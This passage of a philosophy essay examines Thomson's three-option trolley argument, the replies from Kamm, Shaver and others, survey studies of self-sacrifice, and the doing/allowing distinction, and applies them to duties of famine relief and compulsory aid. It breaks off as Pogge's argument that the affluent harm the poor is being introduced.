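Thomson gives the switch a third setting. In Bystander's Three Options, the bystander can do nothing and let the five die. He can throw the switch to the right and kill one workman. Or he can throw it to the left, where he is standing himself, and die. Her argument runs:

1. The bystander must not turn the trolley onto the workman, because he could turn it onto himself instead. If you want to do a good deed and can pay what it costs, then, other things being equal, you may do it only if you pay.
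2. The bystander need not turn the trolley onto himself. Dying for five strangers would be altruism, and morality does not demand it.
3. So he may let the five die.
4. Now take away the third setting, which leaves the ordinary Bystander case. A bystander who would not have turned the trolley onto himself cannot decently think himself entitled to make the workman pay that price.
5. A bystander who *would* have turned it onto himself may not turn it onto the workman either. The workman may be less altruistic, he has no duty to be altruistic, and he has not consented.

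Thomson supports the first step with a comparison, which Jessica Flanigan quotes in her post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Oxfam asks you for a donation. You would like Oxfam to have some money and could send your own, but you don't feel like it, so you steal someone else's and send that. Thomson calls this "pretty bad" and thinks turning the trolley onto the workman is markedly worse, because he loses his life.

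She also doubts that the bystander in the fifth step is admirable. Dying for your children or your friends makes sense, as does dying for younger people when you have little time left. But she thinks there is a serious moral defect in someone who would die merely because he learned that it would save five strangers. She compares him to a man who hears that five strangers need organs and immediately volunteers all of his.

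Thomson makes an exception for the driver of the trolley. Philippa Foot, who invented the trolley case in 1967, had put a driver at the controls and argued that he may steer because negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, outweigh positive duties to help. On Foot's account, a driver who stays on course kills five people, so he should kill one instead, whereas a surgeon who refuses to perform the transplant only lets five people die, so he may not kill. Thomson originally introduced the bystander as a counterexample, since he too would only be letting five people die, yet it seemed that he could turn the trolley. Once she decided that he could not, she was free to accept Foot's explanation. She even held that the driver must steer the trolley so that it kills only himself, if he can.

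Fischer points out in *The Indispensability Argument for the Doing/Allowing Asymmetry* that this left Thomson with a lot to explain. Thomson wrote that she knew of no thoroughly convincing account of why negative duties weigh more than positive ones.

### What the argument means for famine relief

Fischer thinks the main point of Thomson's article is that nobody may force you, in the name of morality, to do more than morality requires. If giving to famine relief goes beyond duty, as most people believe, others may not take your money for it.

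But Thomson's argument does not show that giving goes beyond duty. Its second step concerns dying for five strangers, and almost everyone who thinks that you may refuse to do that also thinks that you must ruin your clothes to save the child in the Pond case. If Singer is right that affluent people must give, then taking what they owe does not force them to go beyond their duty. So Thomson's argument counts against compulsory aid only above the amount that people already owe.

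The comparison with Oxfam seems to offer a stronger defense, since most readers will condemn the thief without first asking what the victim owed. Readers find the thief so unattractive, though, because he has money and prefers to spend somebody else's. Many people who would take from the rich are not like this. The accountant who steals from a billionaire in Unger's example presumably has no million dollars of his own to send. A voter who supports a tax that she will also pay isn't shifting the whole cost onto other people. Even Thomson's rescuers, who took the drug from the locked box, had to offer the owner a share of the cost.

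To condemn the accountant, Thomson would have to use one of her last two steps. The fourth has the strange result that whether the accountant may take the money would depend on how generous he would be if he were rich. The fifth is more promising, but it concerns the billionaire's duties, so it leads back to the question of how much the rich must give.

### Thomson and Unger

Unger used a switch with three settings twelve years before Thomson did, and reached the opposite conclusion. Three claims are in conflict:

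- You may turn a trolley onto a stranger to save several people.
- You need not die to save several people.
- If you may impose a loss on a stranger to save people, you must accept an equal loss yourself to save as many.

Most people accept the first two claims, that you may turn the trolley and that you need not die to save strangers. Unger keeps the first and the third, and infers that you must die. Thomson keeps the second and something close to the third, and infers that you may not turn the trolley. Both inferences are equally valid, so the choice between them depends on which of the first two claims is more certain. Thomson has the stronger case, because a duty to die for strangers is much harder to believe than a duty to leave a switch alone.

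This comparison uses Unger's Reasonable Principle. His argument about money requires only the Weak Principle, which concerns *much smaller* losses, and Thomson cannot derive her conclusion from it. Reversed, the Weak Principle implies that if you need not give $100 to save thirty children, you may not kill one person to save five. But Thomson claims that you need not die, not that you need not give the $100, and the bystander's death would be no smaller a loss than the workman's.

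So Thomson relies on a stronger principle than Unger needs. A reader who rejects Thomson's principle and still thinks it is permissible to turn the trolley has not yet answered Unger's argument about money.

A reader who sides with Thomson can give Unger the pacifist's reply, that there is no permission to kill from which to derive a duty. That leaves the milder cases Unger substituted, in which the trolley hits Bob's leg or his Bugatti. Thomson's reasoning seems to forbid taking the leg if Bob need not give up a leg for two children. It seems to allow destroying the car, since nearly everyone thinks Bob must sacrifice it to save a child. But then we know we may destroy the car only because we already know Bob must sacrifice it, so on Thomson's view Unger's inference from the permission to the duty would be circular.

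The two philosophers also differ about whose duties matter. Unger compares the loss you may impose on someone with the loss you must bear yourself. Thomson, in her fifth step, compares it with the loss the victim must bear. This makes no difference when the loss is a life, because the bystander and the workman would lose the same thing. It matters a great deal when the loss is money, because an accountant with modest savings cannot owe UNICEF a million dollars, but a billionaire might.

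### A toe, an iPod and five hundred people

Flanigan uses Thomson's article to challenge the first premise of Gabbard's argument. The premise's popularity does not persuade her, and she doubts that so many people would turn the trolley if they vividly imagined themselves at the switch. She hesitates to kill Bob even to save five hundred people. She compares the case to torture, which the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks we must refuse to use even to find a ticking bomb. She admits that she does not know what to think when the numbers are high enough.

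She thinks you probably should turn the trolley when Bob would lose only a toe or his iPod and you cannot take the loss yourself. If the side track were empty, it would be awful not to turn it. She asks at what point it becomes wrong to make Bob bear the loss for your good deed, and leaves the question open.

In *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, Shaver (2011) discusses a principle that would answer her. It permits you to impose a loss on another person if, and only if, you would have had a duty to accept that loss in their place. You would have to give up your own iPod to save five lives, so you may destroy Bob's, and the same presumably holds for the toe. Dying to save the five would go beyond your duty, so you may not kill Bob.

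This is a sensible place to draw the line, but it concedes to Gabbard part of what Flanigan had denied him. Affluent people all own things worth no more than an iPod, and if they must give these up to save lives, the same principle lets others take them. A libertarian who rejects even that could say that famine differs from the switch in some important way, or that people have a right to keep even what they wrongly fail to give. Thomson's article provides no argument for either claim.

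### Whether people may impose losses they need not bear

Several philosophers reject the link between imposing a loss on someone else and bearing one yourself. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, begins with Thomson's move from the three-option case back to the two-option case. You may not kill a murderer if you can stop him by shooting him in the leg, but it doesn't follow that you may not kill him when that is the only way to stop him. Thomson could reply that her case differs because the bystander would not take the extra option even if he had it, and he may refuse it. But Kamm thinks that even an option nobody takes can change what is permissible. When you could sacrifice either yourself or another person, you might have to treat that person as you treat yourself, but this requirement might not apply when you can't sacrifice yourself.

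That reveals a gap in the argument, but Kamm does not think it explains the trolley case. She would let the bystander turn the trolley onto the workman even when he could turn it onto himself, so her main disagreement with Thomson is about the first step.

She asks us to imagine five people who will drown unless somebody throws them a life preserver. You and the person next to you each have a spare, but neither of you wants to part with it. If you keep yours and throw your neighbour's, you behave indecently, but you don't seem to do anything impermissible to your neighbour, who ought to have thrown it anyway. Shaver makes the same point with a blackened toenail. A man too selfish to accept one to save five lives should still blacken somebody else's, because otherwise five people will die.

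In another of Kamm's examples, we may impose a small cost on rich people to save many lives, and should begin with the richest. Someone who wrongly spares the richest person may still impose the cost on the next richest. On this view, a government that exempts its favourites from a famine tax treats people unfairly but may still tax the rest. That seems too generous to the government, since the people it taxed could reasonably object that they had to pay because others had better connections. But they could not object that the government should have let the famine victims die.

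Thomson can avoid these examples by adopting the principle that Shaver discusses, which permits imposing a cost that people must bear anyway. Kamm's other examples concern costs that nobody has a duty to volunteer for:

- A government may draft you into the army even if you had no duty to enlist, and even if the people who draft you would not have enlisted.
- You may give evidence that convicts a man, though neither of you would have to testify against himself.
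- You may compete with a business and ruin it to raise funds for a cause, though you need not close your own business for that cause.
- You may put a shield around the five that deflects the trolley towards someone else, though you need not do so if it would deflect the trolley towards you.

The witness and the competitor are weak examples, because a guilty man has forfeited his claim to escape conviction and a shopkeeper has no right to keep his customers. The shield example is much more like the switch, and it would be hard to tell the five that they may not have a shield. The draft is the most relevant example for famine relief because it is organised compulsion. Kamm adds that a drafted person ordinarily may not resist, whereas she thinks the man on the side track may send the trolley back. Anyone defending an aid tax that people may not evade would therefore do better to compare it to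 a draft than to a trolley. They would then have to show that aid to foreigners is a sufficiently urgent public purpose, and Kamm allows that perhaps only governments may draft people.

In Kamm's best example, which involves no killing, you may keep a life preserver that you need, even though five other people will drown without it. But if you don't need it, and could give it either to one drowning man or to the five, you may give it to the five even if the one man objects. You then impose on him a loss that you could have refused to bear yourself. Thomson would say that you only let this man die, while the bystander kills the workman, and Kamm agrees that the difference matters. But if the difference between killing and letting die has to explain the verdict, then the question of who bears the loss no longer explains it, and Thomson's third setting would add little to Foot's original explanation.

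Shaver reaches a similar result in another way. Perhaps the bystander need not die because all people may give extra weight to their own lives. That would explain why the workman need not volunteer, but not why the bystander must give extra weight to the workman's life. The workman surely also has a right not to be killed, but Thomson once thought that the bystander could permissibly infringe it. To appeal to that right now, she would need some further reason to think that he can't.

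Shaver also wonders why an unwilling bystander couldn't hand the switch to somebody who would have died for the five. If the fourth step were the only obstacle, the substitute could turn the trolley. The workman would still die, and the substitute's better character would hardly matter to him.

### Equal respect and equal power

A defender of Thomson may feel that these objections miss the unfairness of sparing yourself and killing another person. William FitzPatrick replies in *Thomson's Turnabout on the Trolley* (2009) that you can respect the workman as an equal without being willing to die in his place, as long as you recognise that he would have had the same right to sacrifice you if your positions had been reversed.

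This is close to Gabbard's Principle of Moral Integrity, which he used to conclude that Bob could turn the trolley onto you. If FitzPatrick is right, fairness demands only the exchange of places, and Gabbard's second step is as well supported as his first. Kamm holds much the same view of impartiality.

Di Nucci, in *Trolleys and Double Effect in Experimental Ethics*, objects that this is the law of the jungle, since whoever reaches the switch first may kill the other. He adds that if you really recognised the workman's right to kill you, you could not defend yourself against him. The charge is overstated, because FitzPatrick's principle describes what respect requires when there is already a good case for imposing a loss, such as saving five lives. It does not permit killing for personal advantage. You can also recognise that someone may permissibly threaten you and still permissibly resist.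 But Di Nucci is right about Bystander's Three Options, where the person at the switch can choose who will die and spares himself because he controls it. FitzPatrick himself called it surprising that this should be permissible.

FitzPatrick also thought that the fifth step begs the question, since people who approve of turning the trolley already believe that the workman's consent is not required. Di Nucci replies that consent was never essential. On his reading, dying for five strangers has no moral value, so the altruistic bystander may not kill the workman, and could justify his own death only by appealing to his freedom to do as he likes with his life. That makes the argument much less useful against compulsory aid, because giving money to starving strangers does have moral value, whether or not dying for them does.

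### The driver and the man on the footbridge

Thomson came to think that a bystander may neither turn the trolley nor push the man off the footbridge, while the driver may steer because he would otherwise kill five people. She thought this solved the trolley problem. Kamm points out that the same reasoning would permit a killing that seems wrong. If the driver could stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man from the bridge onto the track, he would still be choosing between killing five and killing one, but toppling the man seems as wrong for him as for a bystander. So *how* an agent kills still matters, and if it matters for drivers, it may also explain why turning the trolley differs from pushing the man for bystanders.

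Yet Kamm also constructs an argument for Thomson's conclusion that she considers better than any Thomson gave. A trolley is heading for eight people. You can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block a path that you alone would have used to save five others. Kamm thinks you should turn it right and let the five die. But if letting five people die is better than killing one in this case, why may you kill one to avoid letting five die in the Bystander case?

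Kamm's tentative answer is that the five on the main track have a complaint about being hit by the trolley, whereas the five at the end of the blocked path lose only help that you were free not to give. This is at best a partial defence of turning trolleys in general. It also makes the switch a less useful model for famine relief. Most aid provides food or medicine, and Kamm doubts that you may turn a trolley onto a person merely to keep open your path to people who need rescuing.

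Graham, in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, also thinks that Thomson was mistaken to return to Foot's explanation, and proposes another solution.

### Surveys with a third setting

Thomson hoped that her readers would agree that the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself. Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser tested this in a 2011 study with an online questionnaire, the Moral Sense Test. Jesse stands near a switch with one foot stuck in the left-hand track. Five people are on the main track and one is on the right. "What should Jesse do?" According to Di Nucci, in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, the answers were as follows:

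| Wording | Kill the one | Sacrifice Jesse or yourself | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jesse" | 43% | 38% | 18.7% |
| "You" | 48% | 33.7% | 18.2% |

Huebner and Hauser concluded that Thomson's judgment is radically at odds with common sense. If the third setting made it obvious that turning the trolley onto the other person is wrong, far more people should have chosen to do nothing. Di Nucci later observed that almost 60% declined to kill the one person, compared with around 10% in the usual Bystander case. That comparison overstates the support for Thomson, because many of those people preferred another way to save the five. Still, the study weakens her first step, which she presented as one her readers would readily accept.

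Di Nucci complained that Huebner and Hauser had not tested how people answer the two-option case after considering the three-option one. In December 2011 he gave 152 people an online survey in their wording, but with "you" in place of "Jesse". Of the 75 people who answered Thomson's three-option case first, 38.66% then said they should flip the switch in the ordinary Bystander case. Of the 45 who answered the Bystander case first, 66.67% said so. Another 32 people first answered a version with a different stranger on each side track, and 56.25% of them would then flip the switch.

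Di Nucci took this to show that thinking about self-sacrifice changes people's minds, as Thomson had predicted. The drop from 66.67% to 38.66% is large and statistically significant. But he acknowledged in a note that the difference between people who had considered self-sacrifice and those who had considered two strangers was not significant. Any choice among three tracks might have some of the same effect. His respondents were also unusual, in that half of those who saw Thomson's case first chose to do nothing in it, compared with 18.2% in Huebner and Hauser's study with the same wording.

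Both surveys asked what you *should* do, whereas Thomson's claim is about what you *may* do. A person who thinks that turning the trolley is optional can truthfully choose either answer. Bahník, Efendic and Vranka (2020), in *Sacrificing Oneself or Another*, found that such wording affects people's judgments. They gave four cases to 198 German-speaking participants, then to 273 American online workers. In one case, opening a hatch in a damaged submarine lets oxygen reach most of the crew but crushes either you or another crew member. People approved equally of sacrificing themselves and somebody else when asked whether you should do it, but they were more likely to condemn sacrificing somebody else when asked whether it was wrong. This difference between the questions was clear in only two of the four cases. In a further experiment, the asymmetry did not appear when the question was whether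 the sacrifice was *right*.

Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 122 students in India and the United States to rate their approval from 1 to 6. In switch cases, there was no real difference between sacrificing yourself (3.87) and sacrificing another person (3.98). In footbridge cases, jumping scored 3.78 and pushing 3.31. The students therefore drew Thomson's distinction between sacrificing yourself and sacrificing another person only in the footbridge cases, where most of them already disapproved of killing the other person.

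Surveys like these can show that a philosopher has misjudged how many readers will accept a premise, and Di Nucci's suggests that approval of turning the trolley is less firm than the usual 90% figure implies. But they don't reveal whether respondents changed their minds because they noticed an unfairness or because they pictured themselves on the track. Their questions also concern deaths, whereas compulsory aid takes people's money. It would be more useful to vary the Oxfam theft case, giving the thief less money of his own or the victim a clearer duty to donate, and see which change makes people more willing to excuse the theft.

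## The case that letting die is less bad than killing, and what this leaves of the duty to give

Foot ranked negative duties above positive ones, a view to which Thomson eventually returned, and applied this ranking to famine from the start. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she wrote that most of us allow people to starve in India and Africa, and that "there is surely something wrong with us that we do". But she thought it would be nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes allowing them to starve from sending them poisoned food.

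Foot held that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to prevent injury, but she added that the second can be very strict too, so she was not saying that we may choose not to give. Parents, for example, have a positive duty to feed their children. This duty ranks below the duty not to kill, since parents may not murder anyone to get the food, but nobody thinks it is optional. Foot did classify feeding people in faraway countries as charity, which we owe only in a loose sense or perhaps not at all. That classification might excuse people who don't give, but it does not follow from the ranking of the two duties, and she did not argue for it in the essay.

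### Rachels and the starving child

James Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), accepts that Foot's remark describes what most people believe, but argues that they are mistaken. He imagines a man who has a sandwich he doesn't need, but goes on reading while a starving child in the same room dies. Rachels names him Jack Palance, after an actor who played villains, and calls him a moral monster. He then looks for a difference between Palance and people who could send a relief agency the price of a sandwich but don't. He argues that distance affects how we feel about the dying but not what we owe them, and that being unable to save everyone who is starving is no reason to save no one. If Palance called in his friends to watch with him, they would all be monsters, so Rachels thinks we aren't excused by the fact that other people could help too.

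Palance does not kill the child, so the example shows only how bad letting die can be. Rachels said himself that it does not prove letting die to be as bad as killing. For that he had a second argument, which supports what he called the Equivalence Thesis: the bare fact that one act is a killing and another a letting die is not a good reason to judge the first worse. A particular killing may still be worse than a particular letting die, for instance because the killer acts from malice. The argument runs:

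1. If there are the same reasons for and against two acts, neither act is preferable.
2. Killing is wrong mainly because the victim ends up dead and loses a good, his life, that he had before. Letting someone die is objectionable for the same reason. The secondary reasons, such as the grief of survivors, are also the same.
3. So killing and letting die are morally equivalent.

Rachels admitted that the second step rests on induction, since somebody might still find a relevant difference. His main opponent, Richard Trammell, offered an example with two cases. In the first, someone threatens to steal $1,000 from you unless you shoot a stranger. In the second, someone asks you for $1,000 to save a stranger's life. Shooting the stranger seems much worse than refusing to pay. Rachels shared this reaction but did not trust it, because either way the stranger dies and you keep your $1,000.

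In that reply, Rachels counts only what each person ends up with. People who think the shooting is worse object to what you do to the stranger in order to keep your money, so he has assumed the point in dispute. He also suggested why affluent people believe that killing is worse. They can easily live without killing, and they benefit when others refrain from it. A strict duty to save the starving would require them to give up their way of life, and they wouldn't benefit from it because they are in no danger of starving. This may well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

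In *Practical Ethics*, first published in the same year, Singer also denied that killing is intrinsically worse than letting die, but he did not call affluent people murderers. He listed several differences between shooting someone and buying luxuries instead of giving. Unlike most killers, the shopper does not want anyone to die. Anyone can avoid killing, but saving everybody would take moral heroism. Shooting someone is also more certain to cause a death than not donating, and the shopper cannot identify a particular victim. He thought that such differences can make the shopper less blameworthy. But some of them also apply to a motorist who speeds over pedestrian crossings, wishing nobody harm and perhaps never hitting anyone. Singer concluded that failing to help the poor is not murder, but could be as bad as killing someone through reckless driving.

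### Quinn on having a say

Warren Quinn defended the distinction in 1989 by describing what morality would be like without it. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he considers a person trapped on a road, whom others would have to kill to save more people. If killing were no worse than letting die, they could kill him whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. He could rightly refuse only when he had more to lose, and then killing him would be wrong whether or not he refused. So he would have no real say over his body, which would seem to belong "to the human community". Quinn thinks that a person's body is their own only if their say over what happens to it can override other people's greater needs.

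This is the kind of difference Rachels had failed to find. The victim dies either way, but a killer also overrides the victim's authority over his own body. Someone who fails to save him leaves that authority intact and only withholds help.

Quinn's claim is about how much it takes to justify an act. He did not think that unjustified killings are always worse than unjustified failures to help. He compared this to privacy, where your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out other citizens, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. In the same way, Palance may be as wicked as a murderer, even though it would take far more to justify killing the child than leaving her hungry, so Quinn and Rachels can agree about him.

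Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had shown only that people need some special rights over their bodies, not why these should be rights against harm. We could also give priority to rights concerning the upper half of the body. That would be arbitrary, but she thought the rationale for it would be no worse than Quinn's.

### Woollard on imposition

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tried to fill this gap by explaining what doing harm is. Suppose a man with a snakebite will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. If a boulder blocks the road, he may not push it down the slope onto someone trapped below. But if a boulder is already rolling towards the trapped person, he need not stop and block it with his car.

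According to Woollard, the difference depends on the sequence of events that leads to the death. A rolling boulder is part of that sequence, while the absence of a wall that would have stopped it is only a background condition. An agent does harm when a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm when every relevant fact about his behaviour is a background condition. The man who pushes the boulder therefore does harm, while the man who drives past merely allows it, because his failure to help is a background condition like the missing wall.

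Ownership also matters. If the driver's own car happens to be in the boulder's path and he drives it away, Woollard says he only allows the death. If he drives away the victim's car, he does harm, because he removes protection the victim had provided for himself.

Woollard then distinguishes two ways of imposing on people. Doing harm is a *causal imposition*, in which one person's behaviour intrudes on what belongs to another. A duty to prevent harm is a *normative imposition*, in which one person's needs give them a claim on what belongs to another. She argues that nothing is really mine unless I am protected from both. My body would not be mine if others could damage it, or if I had to put it at their service, whenever that did more good overall.

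This answers Howard-Snyder. If I had an equally strong right that nobody *allow* harm to my body, my authority would extend to other people's bodies, because they would have to use their bodies to protect mine. Both protections are *prima facie*, meaning that a strong enough reason can override them.

### The Bystander case as an exception

The Bystander case seems to be evidence against the view that killing is worse than letting die, because most people think the bystander may kill one person rather than let five die. Derek Parfit used the case in 2017 to argue that we have no reason to refrain from redirecting a threat merely because it is heading towards some people and not others. Kamm replied with a version that has five people on each track, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could either throw the switch or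 leave it alone. But he clearly must not throw it. So killing is still worse than letting die in cases like this, and if the bystander may turn the trolley from five people onto one, something must outweigh that difference.

On Quinn's theory, too, a bystander who turns the trolley kills the one, while a bystander who does nothing merely lets the five die. Quinn does count some inaction as killing. If you are on a train that you could stop, and you let it run over someone tied to the track because you want to reach your destination, the train acts as your agent. But a bystander who leaves the switch alone does not want the trolley to go anywhere, so it is not acting as his agent.

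If turning the trolley is permissible, the workman's say over his body gives way to the greater needs of five others, which is awkward for Quinn. But Quinn required only that a person's say *can* override greater needs. The workman still has much authority over his body if nobody may push him off a footbridge or take his organs.

Woollard has a similar difficulty. Turning the trolley is a causal imposition, because a chain of events runs from the bystander's hand to the workman's body. She writes that it can be permissible to destroy one rare tree to save several others, but not to harm one person to save several others from the same harm. Without exceptions, this rule would forbid turning the trolley. But she allows exceptions when the reason is strong enough, as long as they are too limited to undermine the person's authority.

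But saving five lives is just as strong a reason in the Transplant case, and the victim loses just as much. So neither theory alone can explain why one may turn the trolley but may not perform the transplant. Quinn and Woollard must each either add another principle, such as a ban on using people as means, or agree with Thomson that the bystander may not turn the trolley. Both options leave the distinction between doing and allowing in place.

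### The Pond case is also a letting die

A person who walks past the pond fails to save a child who is already drowning, but does not kill the child. On Woollard's account, the passer-by's staying on the bank is a background condition, like the missing wall.

Not donating counts as allowing harm for the same reason. Woollard discusses a case in which your accountant, because of a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of your income to save people in an impoverished village. You tell him not to. Although you acted, you only allowed the villagers to die, because the money is yours. She thinks this would be true even if interest from your account had fed the village for over a year, though you might then have to give the villagers notice. If the money were theirs, taking it would be doing harm. The classification also changes if the affluent help to cause the poverty, as some philosophers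 argue they do.

Walking past the pond and ignoring UNICEF's letter are both cases of letting die, so the distinction between doing and allowing does not separate them. If affluent people need not give because letting die is less bad than killing, then the man who walks past the pond is excused too. Condemning him while excusing them requires some other difference between the two cases. The argument also wrongly assumes that if letting die is less bad than killing, it cannot be very bad. Losing a leg is less bad than dying, but it is still a serious injury.

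In a short reply to Foot's essay, Elizabeth Anscombe gave a reason to think that people can wrong others by letting them die. A doctor has a drug that could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Foot thought the doctor must save the five, but Anscombe thought he could give the drug to the one, because none of the five could say he owed it to them. She thought all six could reproach him if he gave it to nobody, since the drug was there and they needed it. A donor who helps one group of starving people and not another is like the doctor who treats the single patient. Someone who spends the money on a luxury seems closer to the doctor who gives the drug to nobody, although the luxury at least gives its buyer some enjoyment.

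One can also accept the parallel and deny that there is a duty in either case. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, reports that her students readily say you ought to save the child in the pond and that it would be wrong not to, but are more reluctant to say you have a duty to. She suggests that some of them may think the state can force people to do their duty. If so, their reluctance is more relevant to whether aid should be compulsory than to whether people ought to give, because a refusal can be wrong even if nobody may prevent it.

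### A limit on what rescuers must give up

The distinction between killing and letting die can still affect how much the affluent owe. The man with the snakebite must die rather than push the boulder onto someone, but he need not die to stop a boulder that is already rolling. If the distinction is sound, people need not sacrifice as much to save a life as they must to avoid taking one.

Woollard sets the limit by asking how much morality could require of people while leaving them real authority over what is theirs. You may have to drive someone who has had a heart attack to hospital, even if this seriously damages your car, and the car is still yours. But if you had to use your body or your car to save another person even when this would kill you, neither would really belong to you. Woollard doesn't give an exact limit between these extremes. She holds that any exception to your authority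 needs a strong reason, that the exceptions together must not take that authority away, and that your body has much stronger protection than your other resources.

These conditions support a duty to wade into the pond and to send UNICEF $100. They count against Unger's view that you must give away nearly everything you own, since you would then have little left to decide about. The limit falls somewhere between these two demands, but it is unclear where. People who receive a new appeal every month will also want to know whether earlier gifts count towards it.

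Woollard's defence of the limit is also weaker for money than for bodies. It depends on the claim that some things genuinely belong to us, and her clearest example is the body. A follower of Singer could agree that your kidneys are yours in this sense but doubt that your surplus savings are yours while other people starve. Woollard could correctly reply that her argument is compatible with any account of what belongs to whom, but for that reason it cannot settle how much of an affluent person's money is protected.

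Her two protections also clarify how the bystander's case relates to the donor's. At the switch, the obstacle is the workman's protection from harm. The bystander's protection from having to help hardly matters, because moving a switch requires almost nothing of him. A donor harms nobody, so the only obstacle is the donor's own protection from having to help. In these terms, Unger compares overriding the workman's protection to save five people with overriding the donor's, for $100, to save thirty. Woollard's example of the car suggests that damage to property can be justified even without the feature that might seem to make trolley cases special, which is that the bystander only redirects an existing threat.

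A reader who agrees with Thomson that turning the trolley is wrong can't use this comparison, but still has to explain why the owner of the car must help.

### Kagan's challenge

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan attacks both halves of ordinary morality: *constraints*, which forbid us to harm people even for the greater good, and *options*, which allow us to favour ourselves when we could do more good for others. He uses the term "moderate" for a person who accepts both.

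A moderate who defends constraints has to say what doing harm is, and Kagan argues that the obvious definitions fail. One says that you do harm if the harm would not have happened had you never existed. Kagan's counterexample is a prince who squanders his inheritance, begs his elder brother, the new king, for food, and starves because the king refuses. Had the king never existed, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, yet the king only let him die. Another definition says that you do harm if the harm would not have happened had you reacted differently. This implies that everyone who could have saved a drowning swimmer and did not has killed her, so the distinction between killing and letting die disappears. Woollard's definition avoids both results, because the king withholds food that is his own and the onlooker merely fails to intervene.

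Options raise a different problem. Moderates usually defend them by saying that always doing the most good would require too much sacrifice. Samuel Scheffler turned this thought into a prerogative to multiply your own losses by a number *M*. Kagan pointed out that the same multiplier would allow you to *cause* harm, not just allow it, to avoid a loss of your own. If *M* is large enough that you may refuse to pay $1,000 to save a stranger, the prerogative would also permit you to shoot the stranger in Trammell's example, where the shooting saves you $1,000.

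Hardly anyone accepts that. Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, quotes Kagan's conclusion that the moderate needs "overriding independent reasons why an agent must not do harm". Woollard's theory supplies such a reason, since the stranger's body belongs to the stranger. But a moderate who adopts this theory can no longer defend keeping your money by the cost of giving alone. The defence now depends on the money being yours, and on the claim that this particular need is not strong enough to override your authority over it.

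### Demandingness and the costs of receiving no help

Many people reject Singer's conclusion without any theory of killing and letting die, simply because they think it is too demanding. Philosophers direct this demandingness objection mainly at consequentialism. Sobel states it sympathetically in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* (2020), using the example of Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and went back to Maryland at least 13 times, at great risk, to free between 70 and 300 people. She could probably have made one more journey. A moral theory that implies she was immorally selfish for not making it seems unsuitable for human beings.

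Sobel nevertheless thinks that the objection cannot succeed on its own. In his 2007 paper, he imagines that Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. People who make the objection say that requiring Joe to give up a kidney would be too demanding. But if morality allows him to keep both, Sally loses her life, which is a greater loss than Joe's would be. If we count everyone's losses, Sally has the stronger complaint.

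The objection works only if the burdens that a moral view *requires* people to bear matter more than the burdens it *allows* to fall on people who receive no help. In a famine, a morality that lets affluent people keep their money allows an extremely heavy burden to fall on the people who starve. Giving more weight to required burdens is very close to distinguishing between doing and allowing harm. So anyone who makes the objection has already assumed that consequentialism is wrong about this distinction, and cannot use the objection to show that consequentialism is wrong about it.

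Sobel considers several ways to restate the objection. One is that the total cost of obeying consequentialism over a lifetime is too high, and another is that its demands never let up. But hungry people get no respite either. A third is that only the costs people must impose on themselves count. In that case, a moral code could become much less demanding if, instead of requiring people to give up their own kidneys, it required them to take each other's by force. That code seems worse, and no gentler in any important way. Similarly, if giving half your income is too much to ask, it is not obviously an improvement to have someone else take it as compulsory aid.

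Sobel considers Woollard's *Dimensions of Demandingness* (2016) the best reply to several of these worries. It argues that our judgments about demandingness reflect more than one distinction between kinds of cost. Woollard suggests, in a passage Sobel quotes, that it should generally be reasonable to expect people to choose to do what morality asks. This would explain why Joe's costs get special attention, since Joe, unlike Sally, has a choice to make. Lichtenberg similarly rejects the idea that what morality demands is unaffected by how hard people find it, because there is no sharp line between what people cannot do and what they find very difficult.

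Sobel has two answers. First, the reply works only if people have much stronger reasons to protect their own interests than to help others in desperate need. If we all have powerful reasons to prevent deaths, it may be reasonable to expect us to give a great deal. Second, suppose Sally could save herself by stealing Joe's kidney. Nearly everyone thinks she must not, even though she will die otherwise. Expecting Sally to accept death is at least as demanding as expecting Joe to give up a kidney. To hold that Sally can be required to make her sacrifice but Joe cannot, one must again assume that doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it.

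The second answer seems decisive against the objection as an independent argument, but it does not show that Singer is right. Sobel allows that our sense that consequentialism demands too much may be a sign of some other fault in it, and someone who accepts Woollard's defence of the distinction can say what that fault is. But that person must also accept her limit, which protects Joe's kidney much better than his money.

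Tim Mulgan's example, which Sobel also discusses, is closer to most donors' situation. A woman called Affluent has already given a significant amount to charity and spends some of what is left on expensive theatre tickets. Most people think it unreasonable to condemn her. The price of the tickets cannot be what excuses her, since she would be obliged to sacrifice as much to pull a child out of a pond. If she may go to the theatre, it is probably because of what she has already given, an excuse that is not available to someone who has given nothing.

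## The case that the affluent are harming the poor, not merely failing to help

The demandingness objection and Woollard's limit on what rescuers must give up both assume that affluent people have merely failed to help. But suppose the passer-by had pushed the child into the pond. Few people would deny that he then has a stronger reason to wade in, as Lichtenberg (2010) observes in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, even if he pushed the child by accident. If affluent people help to cause the poverty that kills others, the distinction between doing and allowing harm counts against them, because they are breaking the stricter duty not to harm and owe their victims compensation.

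If the affluent are harming the poor, the dispute over compulsory aid also changes, because a libertarian who opposes taxing people to help strangers can hardly object to making people pay for damage they have done.

### Pogge's three grounds

The philosopher Thomas Pogge gave the best-known version of this argument in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He imagines that we discover people on Venus who are very badly off and whom we could help with little sacrifice. If we did nothing, we would violate a positive duty of beneficence but no negative duty, because we would have contributed nothing to their misery. Pogge thinks the poor on Earth are in a different position, for three reasons.

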